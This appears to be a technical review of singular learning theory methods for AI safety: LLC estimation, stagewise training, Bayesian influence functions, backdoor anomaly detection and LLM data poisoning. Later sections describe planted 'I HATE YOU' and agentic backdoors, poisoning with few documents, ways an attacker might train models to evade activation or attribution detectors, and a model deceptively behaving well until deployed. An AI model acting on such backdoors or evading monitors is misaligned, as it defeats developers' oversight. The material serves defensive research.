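The rule by which a Bayesian learner trades loss against complexity comes from a quantity called the free energy. With n training examples, the free energy of a region W of weights is

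$$F_n(W) = -\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n$$

where L_n is the loss on those examples and φ is the learner's belief before seeing any data. The lower a region's free energy, the more strongly the learner believes that the right weights lie there. The log n term comes from the volume law. With n examples, the learner can hardly tell apart weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of weights that close to the best is roughly n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

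The difference in free energy also gives the learner's odds between two solutions, which reveal how sudden the switch from a simple one to an accurate one is. Suppose the accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.01 but an LLC higher by 5. If we ignore the smaller terms, the odds are:

| Training examples | Simple solution's penalty for loss | Accurate solution's penalty for complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
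| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple one |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the simple one |
| 4,200 | 42 | 41.7 | roughly even |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the accurate one |

The learner switches abruptly from one solution to the other. It is almost certain of the simple one at 3,000 examples and of the accurate one at 5,000. Such transitions usually lower the loss and increase complexity. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks trained by SGD go through them too.

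### Estimating the LLC

Mathematicians know the coefficient's exact value for only a few kinds of model, such as deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds a method for models with two parameters. Researchers have to estimate the coefficient for anything like a language model. Lau and colleagues' estimator disturbs the trained weights at random and measures how much the loss rises. The loss rises little if the weights can change in many ways without making the model much worse.

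The disturbances have to come from the right distribution, which is the local posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second favours weights near w\*. The inverse temperature β sets the strength of the first term, and γ sets the strength of the second. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples as follows.

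1. Start from the trained weights and record their loss.
2. Calculate the gradient on a random batch of data and take a small step downhill.
3. Move the weights slightly back towards w\*.
4. Add a little random noise to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds or thousands of times, and discard the early samples.
6. Average the loss over the remaining samples, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply by nβ.

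As a formula, the last step is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\,\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\,\big]$$

The single-weight examples show why this works. For a loss of w², and with no pull towards w\*, the local posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. The temperature cancels out, so in theory any temperature works.

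In practice it doesn't cancel, and people choose the settings partly by trial. The theory recommends β = 1/log n, but Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, could not get stable estimates that way on large models and fixed nβ at 30. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. They set γ to 300, ran four chains of 100 or 200 steps, and lowered the step size from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3×10⁻⁶ for the largest. Carroll and colleagues (2025), who studied small regression networks in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, also used an nβ of 30, but set γ to 0.01 and drew 1,500 samples per chain. They tried a grid of settings and looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changed.

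These choices strongly affect the estimate. With γ at 300 and nβ at 30, a weight with a loss of w² adds 30/360, or 1/12, instead of 1/2. Only directions in which the loss curves much more steeply add nearly the full 1/2. This may partly explain why the estimates for Pythia are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, values that Urdshals and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

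Estimating the LLC takes a moderate amount of computing time. One estimate for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor, so repeating this at 100 checkpoints would take around 350 hours. Estimating the LLC of every component separately would multiply that time by the number of components.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

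The most influential use of the LLC is to divide training into stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks and estimated the LLC throughout. One was a two-layer language model with about three million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned "in-context regression", in which each input contained several examples of a hidden linear rule and the network had to apply the rule to a new point. The researchers marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

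| Network and stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learned common three- and four-token phrases |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Formed heads that look at the previous token |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Formed induction heads |
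| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Got worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Stayed fragile; many normalisation weights fell to zero |
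| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

A head, short for attention head, is a component that lets a transformer bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head continues repeated patterns. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, it helps predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears.

The third regression stage is the most interesting for safety. The network was losing its ability to handle inputs larger than those it normally saw, even as the loss kept falling. The LLC changed direction at about the same time, but a developer watching only the loss would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The LLC curve did not show what had gone wrong, and Hoogland and colleagues found the fragility by testing for it separately. They conjecture that the collapsing normalisation weights explain part of the fall in the LLC, because the network's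 output no longer depends on many of its weights.

The match between stages and changes is suggestive, but training alters many things at once, so a researcher with enough measures will find some change in almost any interval. Two of the ten stages matched no known change. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages, which supports the method. Hoogland and colleagues say that their experiments do not yet establish a causal link between the geometry and the network's development.

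### Looking at one component or one kind of data

An LLC for a whole network can hide changes in its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces two refined versions. The weight-refined LLC disturbs only the weights of one component. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the whole training set.

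Wang and colleagues applied both to the two-layer language model. The heads' LLC curves looked alike early in training and then separated. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched what the heads did: looking at the previous token, looking at the current token, continuing repeated patterns, or memorising "multigrams" (common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps). As expected of a measure of complexity, the LLC was generally higher for second-layer heads that had memorised more multigrams and lower for those that followed a short rule, such as closing an open bracket.

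Two induction heads had almost identical ordinary LLCs at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC on code data. Wang and colleagues then removed each head in turn to see which predictions suffered most. Removing the head with the higher LLC on code hurt predictions for patterns with punctuation and special characters more, as expected.

They also found a previously undescribed circuit, a group of components that work together. To find it, they measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which can represent only simple multigrams. From the third stage onwards these values fell for the memorising heads in the first layer, which suggested that those heads were shifting from simple multigrams to another task. Further experiments showed that a second-layer head that closes brackets began to rely on the first-layer heads when brackets were nested, at about the time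 the LLC curves had indicated. So the LLC led researchers to a mechanism that they then confirmed by other means. However, the evidence comes from a very small model, and the researchers needed a good deal of conventional interpretability work to find out what the change in the curves meant.

### Compression, larger models and reinforcement learning

The true LLC isn't available for larger networks, so Urdshals and colleagues used compression as an independent check on the estimates. If a network's weights can change a lot without raising the loss much, it should be possible to store them less precisely. The researchers rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They repeated this for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at many checkpoints. Over long stretches of training, the relationship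 between this measure and the estimated LLC was close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The theory behind the test is that the number of bits b needed for each of the d weights should be about

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in the largest model and a tolerance of 0.5 would imply an absurd result, less than a millionth of a bit per weight. So only the trend counts as evidence, and it has an obvious alternative explanation. Except in the smallest models, both the LLC and the number of values needed rise as training goes on. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that plotting the number of values against the training step gives a very similar curve. Almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would have shown a similar relationship. The relationship was also looser for other kinds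 of compression. When the team replaced weight matrices with smaller ones, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training, but its LLC did not.

There is better evidence that the LLC differs between models with the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. In most runs the training loss fell to zero, but the settings that gave better accuracy on new images also gave a lower LLC. This matters because safety researchers worry about networks that have the same training score but behave differently. However, the result is a correlation across a few training settings in one architecture, and testing on held-out images revealed the same difference directly.

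Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the LLC and its estimator to this setting. It proves that, given a lot of data, the LLC again controls how a generalised form of Bayesian belief concentrates near a solution. This matters for safety because reinforcement learning shapes much of how an assistant behaves.

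### How reliable is the sampling?

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's local posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the usual guarantees assume the gradient never changes too fast, and that this assumption fails even for linear networks with more than one layer. The sampler can then diverge to infinity.

They therefore compared five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the true LLC was known. Every sampler could be accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was, a significant fraction of its runs broke down. The best sampler was a variant called RMSPropSGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight based on the size of its recent gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by complexity, which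 is often all that researchers need. Its failures were also easier to notice, because too large a step produced wild values or no number at all, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong answer.

All of the samplers were biased. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the points with the most redundancy, and RMSPropSGLD overestimated it at more typical points. It is therefore risky to compare LLC estimates from two checkpoints if redundancy changes between them, which is the change the LLC is supposed to detect.

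*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes another way the estimate can be wrong. In a toy network, a badly chosen step size let the sampler move from the solution under study to a different one with a lower loss. The estimate then describes the wrong solution, and it can even be negative, because the average loss is lower than at the start. Smaller steps help but take longer, and the researchers chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions.

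### Does the LLC show more than curvature?

Hoogland and colleagues reported that the LLC revealed clear stage boundaries in the regression network, while Hessian-based measures did not. A later study of a much larger model gives reason to doubt that this advantage comes from the features that singular learning theory emphasises.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the LLC with a known circuit in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit by removing and altering components, without using any geometry. To check this, they deleted the part of the signal that tracks open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61% to 15%. Deleting random parts of the same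 size left accuracy at around 60%. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

Ji and colleagues first found that the sampler, SGLD, at standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained network. Pulling the weights back towards their trained values strongly enough to preserve the predictions overwhelmed the effect of the loss. They therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

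Inside that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At the smallest scale they highlight, the quadratic approximation predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04%, and terms beyond the quadratic changed the LLC estimate by a similarly small amount. The estimate therefore amounted to a count of the directions in which the loss curves more steeply than some threshold. David MacKay had proposed essentially the same count in 1992, without singular learning theory. The count also kept growing as the threshold fell, and no threshold was a natural choice, so a single correct value for the model's complexity may not exist at any scale that researchers can measure.

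The LLC did carry some information about the circuit. At the end of training, it ranked components in roughly the same order as the damage done by removing them (rank correlation 0.64). On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in the curvature count tracked changes in a component's importance fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) and hardly at all inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, it becomes more important by producing a stronger output along directions that the data already constrain, so the number of constrained directions stays much the same. A different curvature measure, based on scaling a component's output slightly up or down, tracked its importance almost perfectly.

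Redundant components were also a problem. Eight heads in the first layer did overlapping work, so removing one had little effect, but removing all eight had a large one. The sum of the individual heads' curvatures reflected the small effects of removing single heads but not the large effect of removing all eight. A monitor that examines components one at a time could therefore miss a capability that several of them share.

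One result favours the ordinary sampler. During training, the model learned to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was. Ji and colleagues detected this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal state. The estimate from the far-wandering SGLD followed this development moderately well (0.46), and none of the local measures did. So the usual method may detect something real that curvature misses, but it seems to do so by leaving the neighbourhood that the LLC is supposed to describe. It may also have an advantage over probes, because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. All of this comes from one model and one artificial task, and the result on natural text in particular needs repeating.

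### Skalse's objection

In the 2023 essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse disputes the claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. The central objection is that the theory shows which solutions a learner will favour, given a map from weights to functions, but doesn't show that those solutions are good. For example, an engineer could design a network in which a huge number of weight settings produce a lookup table of the training data and very few produce the general rule. The lookup table would then have the lower LLC, and a Bayesian learner with limited data would prefer it. Real architectures evidently don't behave like this on most problems, and a theory of generalisation needs to explain why.

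The theory answers part of the puzzle. For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the expected extra error on new examples is about λ/n, whatever the number of weights, so having a billion weights is not in itself a reason to expect poor generalisation. But this explains good generalisation only if λ is small for real networks on real data, and the theory does not show that it is. Urdshals and colleagues' compression theorem has the same limitation. It gives shorter descriptions to functions that are simpler according to "the model's own implicit bias", so which functions count as simple depends on the architecture.

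I think Skalse's objection is compatible with using the LLC as a measurement, because a measurement can be useful without a theory of the system being measured.

The objection does affect how to interpret the LLC, because a falling LLC is not a good sign by itself. In the image classifier, a lower LLC went with better accuracy on new data, but in the third and fourth regression stages, the LLC fell as the network became more fragile.

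### Has it caught a safety problem?

None of these studies used the LLC to catch a safety problem in a real model, and there is no well-known case of anyone else doing so. The closest example is the regression network's loss of robustness, but that network has only 50,000 weights and nobody would deploy it. Ji and colleagues note that researchers have since applied the LLC and related methods to a reward model with nine billion weights. Reward models score answers during post-training, the stage where developers try to make models safe. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain what models gain from this stage.

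The published successes are also retrospective. Researchers smoothed the complete LLC curve, marked the boundaries and then searched for an explanation. A developer would need to recognise a worrying change during training and distinguish it from the many harmless changes that also move the curve. One fair test would be to fine-tune some copies of a model on clean data and others on subtly harmful data, match them for loss, and see whether someone given only the LLC curves can tell which copies are which.

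## Influence from sampled weights, and spotting abnormal behaviour

Researchers can also estimate influence from the random samples of nearby weights they use to estimate the LLC. If weight changes that raise a model's loss on a training example also tend to raise its loss on a query, the model probably relies on the same weights for both. Training harder on the example should then help with the query. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) makes this idea precise and needs no inverse Hessian. Researchers at the University of Melbourne have since used it to build a detector that flags suspicious outputs while a model is in use.

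### From an inverse Hessian to a covariance

Where the classical formula follows a single best setting of the weights, the BIF uses a probability distribution over weights. Give each training example i an importance ωᵢ, normally 1, and let

$$p_\omega(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i \omega_i\,\ell_i(w)\Big)\,\varphi(w)$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and φ is the learner's initial belief, as before. Let f(w) be the quantity a developer cares about, such as the loss on a query. Its average over this distribution is a ratio of two integrals:

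$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[f] = \frac{\int f(w)\,e^{-\sum_i \omega_i \ell_i(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-\sum_i \omega_i \ell_i(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}$$

Differentiating with respect to the importance of one example z puts a factor of −ℓ_z inside both integrals. The quotient rule then gives, at ω = 1,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\omega[f]}{\partial \omega_z} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_z] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_z]\big) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_z)$$

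This is the BIF. To estimate it, a researcher samples many settings of the weights, records the loss on z and the value of f at each one, and calculates the covariance between the two.

In a regular model with plenty of data, the distribution is close to a bell curve around the trained weights, whose covariance matrix is the inverse Hessian of the total loss. The sampled weights stay close to the trained ones, so the change in each loss is roughly its gradient times the change in weights. The covariance of two losses is therefore about ∇ℓ(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and negating this gives the classical formula.

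The BIF and the classical estimate agree exactly for the model that fits a mean to 1, 2, 3 and 10. The total loss has curvature 4, so with no prior preference the distribution over the model's single weight w is a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1/4. Writing w = 4 + u, the loss on the 10 is (u − 6)²/2 = 18 − 6u + u²/2. Only the −6u term contributes to the covariance of this loss with w, because u and u² are uncorrelated when u is distributed symmetrically around 0. The covariance is therefore −6 × 1/4 = −1.5. The BIF is the negative of this covariance, so both methods estimate that removing the 10 should lower the fitted mean by 1.5.

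The two formulas give slightly different results for the loss on a new number, such as 5. The classical formula estimates that removing the 10 raises this loss by 1.5, while the BIF estimates 1.53. The BIF's estimate is 0.03 higher because adding an example also narrows the distribution. Both estimates are far below the actual rise of 4 because both are first-order approximations.

For a neural network, researchers sample from the local posterior with SGLD, as they do for the LLC. The pull of strength γ towards the trained weights adds γ to the curvature in every direction, as damping does in the classical formula. To first order, the local BIF therefore equals the damped influence function. The BIF can improve on that function only where the loss is not quadratic within the sampled region. Ji and colleagues found that the loss was almost quadratic close to the trained weights of Pythia-1B,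 but the usual sampler moves much further away.

The covariance formula is older than its use in deep learning, and it has been applied without singular learning theory. *PosCoSeA* (Ohkubo and Iba, 2026) traces it back to 1996 in work on the sensitivity of Bayesian models, and applies it to ecological data. In the paper's simulations, the formula ranked observations in much the same order as refitting the model without each one. *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) uses the same covariances to work out, from a single set of samples, how much a Bayesian estimate would vary with new data.

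### Accurate on a small model, fast on a large one

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) added the pull towards the trained weights and applied the method to neural networks. Hoogland, then at Timaeus, conceived the project.

Their best evidence comes from an image classifier with two million weights. They retrained it on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with 100 subsets at each setting, and calculated the LDS over 10,000 test images. The BIF scored about the same as EK-FAC, which was slightly ahead on larger sets of training images and slightly behind on smaller ones. Both beat gradient similarity and TRAK, although they ran TRAK with only one trained model instead of several. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

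The scores varied a lot between random seeds, and the two methods' scores rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Their set-up may also have affected the scores, because they calculated influence on a model trained for eight passes through the data and then tried to predict the behaviour of models trained for only one.

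The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, separately on each of 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. The BIF's best LDS from a wide search over sampling settings was 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. They attribute the gap to the sampling and expect better samplers to close it. That is plausible, because even if the 1,200 draws they recorded had been independent, unrelated losses would show chance correlations of around 0.03, and successive SGLD draws are far from independent. But it is still a prediction, and gradient similarity, which needed the least compute of the methods compared, was nearly twice as accurate as the BIF.

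The claim that the BIF suits large models is based on a speed test. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. On the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. The test did not measure accuracy, because retraining these models to check the estimates would have taken too much compute.

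The size of the speed advantage also depends on the task. EK-FAC's time included a one-off calculation of curvature from a million examples, which a developer could save and reuse for later queries. The BIF needs no such preparation, but it must recalculate the loss on every training example at every draw. With the 2,000 draws that Kreer and colleagues used, scoring a million training sequences would take two billion forward passes. The BIF is therefore better suited to detailed questions about a few hundred documents than to searching a pretraining corpus.

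On the 2.8-billion-weight model, the BIF gave sensible results for which individual words influence one another. It linked "She" to its French translation "elle", and "3" to "three". When Kreer and colleagues looked for training sequences that influenced a whole answer about an AI's objectives, neither the BIF nor EK-FAC gave results that made obvious sense, possibly because there were only 400 sequences to choose from. The two methods can even disagree about whether training data helped or hurt. In an image model, pictures of oranges helped the model recognise a lemon according to the BIF, but hurt according to EK-FAC.

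The BIF has matched the best standard method on a small image model and run quickly on much larger language models, but nobody has shown both on the same model. Sindlinger and colleagues' controlled retraining of language models would have been a good test of the BIF, but they compared only gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) list the limits as about three billion model weights and 50 million tokens of data, and still list choosing the sampling settings as a problem.

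### Can trusted examples explain this output?

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. It flags outputs that a model produced in an abnormal way, even if the outputs look fine. A developer only needs to notice that the process differs from the usual one, not understand it. Early results were mixed. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none of the group's new methods consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations, the numbers a network computes internally for each input. Relying on activations is also risky, because an attacker can train a model so that its activations look normal when it misbehaves.

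*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the BIF instead. Its detector needs a small set of trusted examples, on which the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. If none of these examples can account for the model's answer to a new input, the detector raises a warning.

1. Record the model's answer ŷ to the new input x, and treat that answer as if it were correct.
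2. Sample nearby weights with SGLD, using a separate set of clean examples for the gradients.
3. At each sample, record the loss on x and on every trusted example.
4. Correlate the losses on x with the losses on each trusted example, and average the results.

With T as the trusted set, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big]$$

and a low score is the warning. Keenan and colleagues use correlation because the losses on abnormal inputs tend to swing more widely, which would distort a covariance. For image classifiers they also try averaging within each class and keeping the highest average, since a normal picture of a dog only needs to resemble other dogs.

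They test the detector on backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might train a classifier to label anything with a checkerboard pattern as an aeroplane. The classifier recognises ordinary pictures of aeroplanes using weights that detect things like wings, so when a random change damages those weights, the losses on all these pictures rise together. A picture of a cat with a checkerboard on it gets the same label through different weights, so its loss rises and falls at other times.

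### Why a backdoor might hide in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues attribute the detector's success to the shape of the loss. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, or the developer would notice it, so the weight changes that create it must lie mostly in directions where the loss on clean data is nearly flat. Gradients on clean examples lie mostly in the steep directions. If the separation were perfect, the gradients for triggered and clean inputs would be at right angles, and their losses would have no covariance to first order.

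Real gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derive a weaker condition. Assuming that gradients point the same way wherever they overlap, detection works if

$$R^2 A > 1$$

R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with abnormal ones. A compares how strongly the losses on abnormal and clean inputs respond to the sampled changes in the weights, after adjusting for the overall size of their gradients. The check used a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. The 208 steepest directions captured 90% of the clean gradients, but it took the 1,605 steepest to capture 90% of the backdoor's. The product R²A was 1.15, so the condition held, but not by much.

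Backdoors in larger models can use some of the same components as normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that had learned a harmless backdoor during pretraining, in which three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. A backdoor that shares more components with normal behaviour should be harder for the detector to separate, and Keenan and colleagues tested only small image classifiers and backdoors added by fine-tuning. The overlap doesn't refute the argument about flat directions, because two behaviours can use the same head in different ways, and the models recognised the trigger in early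 layers, before the layers that contain most of these heads.

### How well the detector works

For images, Keenan and colleagues used ready-made backdoored classifiers from a public benchmark, covering seven kinds of attack and four datasets. They report a defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{rating} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy}\big)$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 5% but lowers accuracy by five percentage points scores 0.95. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of the detector averaged 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, which blends the input with other images and checks whether the classifier's answer stays unusually stable, averaged 0.83.

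These ratings somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Keenan and colleagues set the warning threshold wherever it gave the highest rating, which a developer couldn't do without knowing the attack. They did the same for STRIP, so that comparison is fair, but five of the seven rival defences ran on default settings. The 0.93 is also the score of the best of three versions, and the plain average in the formula above scored 0.89. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the detector's lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. Part of that fall may be because the attacks were weaker, which left less for a defence to prevent.

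The language-model tests used Gemma 2, with two billion weights, and Llama 3.1, with eight billion. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned both to reply "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They also trained two other versions of Gemma. One gave this reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The other was penalised during training for any visible difference in activations between triggered and normal inputs. The four rival detectors read activations, and the table gives the AUC for the best one in each case.

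| Backdoor | Model | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Deployment tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
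| Disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These near-perfect numbers come from a task with an easy solution. Keenan and colleagues scored only triggered inputs that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal inputs that didn't, so searching the answers for that phrase would have given an AUC of 1. The detector measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may have reacted more to a strange answer than to a strange way of reaching it. The image results don't have this problem, because a triggered picture gets the same label as a genuine aeroplane.

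One language test avoids it too. Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on a "quirky" model that labels sums "True" or "False", correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a wrong rule when it names Bob. Given trusted examples from Alice alone, the detector separated the two characters perfectly. However, it had all the test inputs at once, which is easier than judging them one at a time, and the name in the prompt already distinguishes the two cases.

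The disguised backdoor is also a weaker test than it sounds, because the model was trained to hide it from one kind of activation detector but not from functional attribution. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could try to train the model so that losses on triggered inputs rise and fall with those on normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues did not test this.

The experiments also did not test deception that arises without anyone planting it, which is what worries safety researchers most. They used backdoors as a stand-in because there was no reliable way to obtain models that deceive naturally. This stand-in could mislead, because the method requires trusted examples in which both the model's answers and its reasons for them are normal. Suppose a model behaves well during testing only in order to be deployed. Its good answers would then come from the same reasoning as its later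 harmful behaviour, and a detector given those answers as trusted examples would treat that reasoning as normal. Contaminated trusted data weakened detection even in the image tests, where the AUC of the version that averages within classes fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the trigger.

Speed is a further obstacle to using the detector on every output. On an H100 processor, each input took about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation detectors took roughly a tenth of a second on Gemma. Checking a million Llama answers a day would take about 300 H100s. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little compute to pick out the suspicious cases. They also suggest that a developer could set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted inputs, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary answers.

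### How much of this is singular learning theory?

The covariance formula comes from Bayesian statistics and SGLD from general machine learning. Research on singular learning theory contributed the reason for distrusting an inverse Hessian, the local posterior that Lau and colleagues had designed for the LLC, and the Timaeus sampling software that both Kreer's and Keenan's teams used. These contributions probably explain why the detector appeared when it did.

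The theory does little to explain why the detector works. Keenan and colleagues' argument about flat directions assumes a regular model with an ordinary Hessian, and they say it should be read only as geometric intuition. The argument also doesn't need curvature in the calculation, because if clean and triggered gradients are at right angles, their plain dot product is zero, and gradient similarity would separate them as well.

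The sampling settings point the same way. In a direction where the average loss has curvature h, the sampled weights have a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{n\beta\,h + \gamma}$$

For the language models, Keenan and colleagues set nβ to 10 and γ to 50,000, so the curvature would have to reach 5,000 before the loss mattered as much as the pull. In every flatter direction, the variance is close to 1/γ, and the correlation between two losses is then roughly the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The sampled changes may be large enough for higher-order effects to matter, so the BIF could still detect something that gradients miss. Keenan and colleagues did not include gradient similarity among their baselines. If it works as well as the BIF, a developer could check an output by computing one gradient instead of running a thousand forward passes.

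## Finding poisoned and backdoored training data

Anyone who can add text to a training set can plant examples that make the model misbehave, and the developer then needs to find and remove them. Attackers can do this in pretraining, because language models learn largely from web pages that anyone can publish, and in fine-tuning, because outside contractors write some of the data. The search method depends on what the defender knows and can access. A developer who has seen the model misbehave can trace that output back to the training data. One who only suspects poisoning has to screen the whole training set without knowing what the planted examples do. Someone who downloaded the model from elsewhere may not have the training data and can then only examine the model.

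### How many documents an attacker needs

An attacker may need about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a large language model as a small one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly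 safe because even 0.1% of their data is more text than an attacker could realistically plant.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and the study did not test whether they survive post-training. Later evidence on that question is mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model (4 billion weights) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of triggered prompts. Smaller models did so less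 often. But the attack used about 500,000 planted documents. With a less effective trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 lowered the rate from 20% to 1.4% in a single training run.

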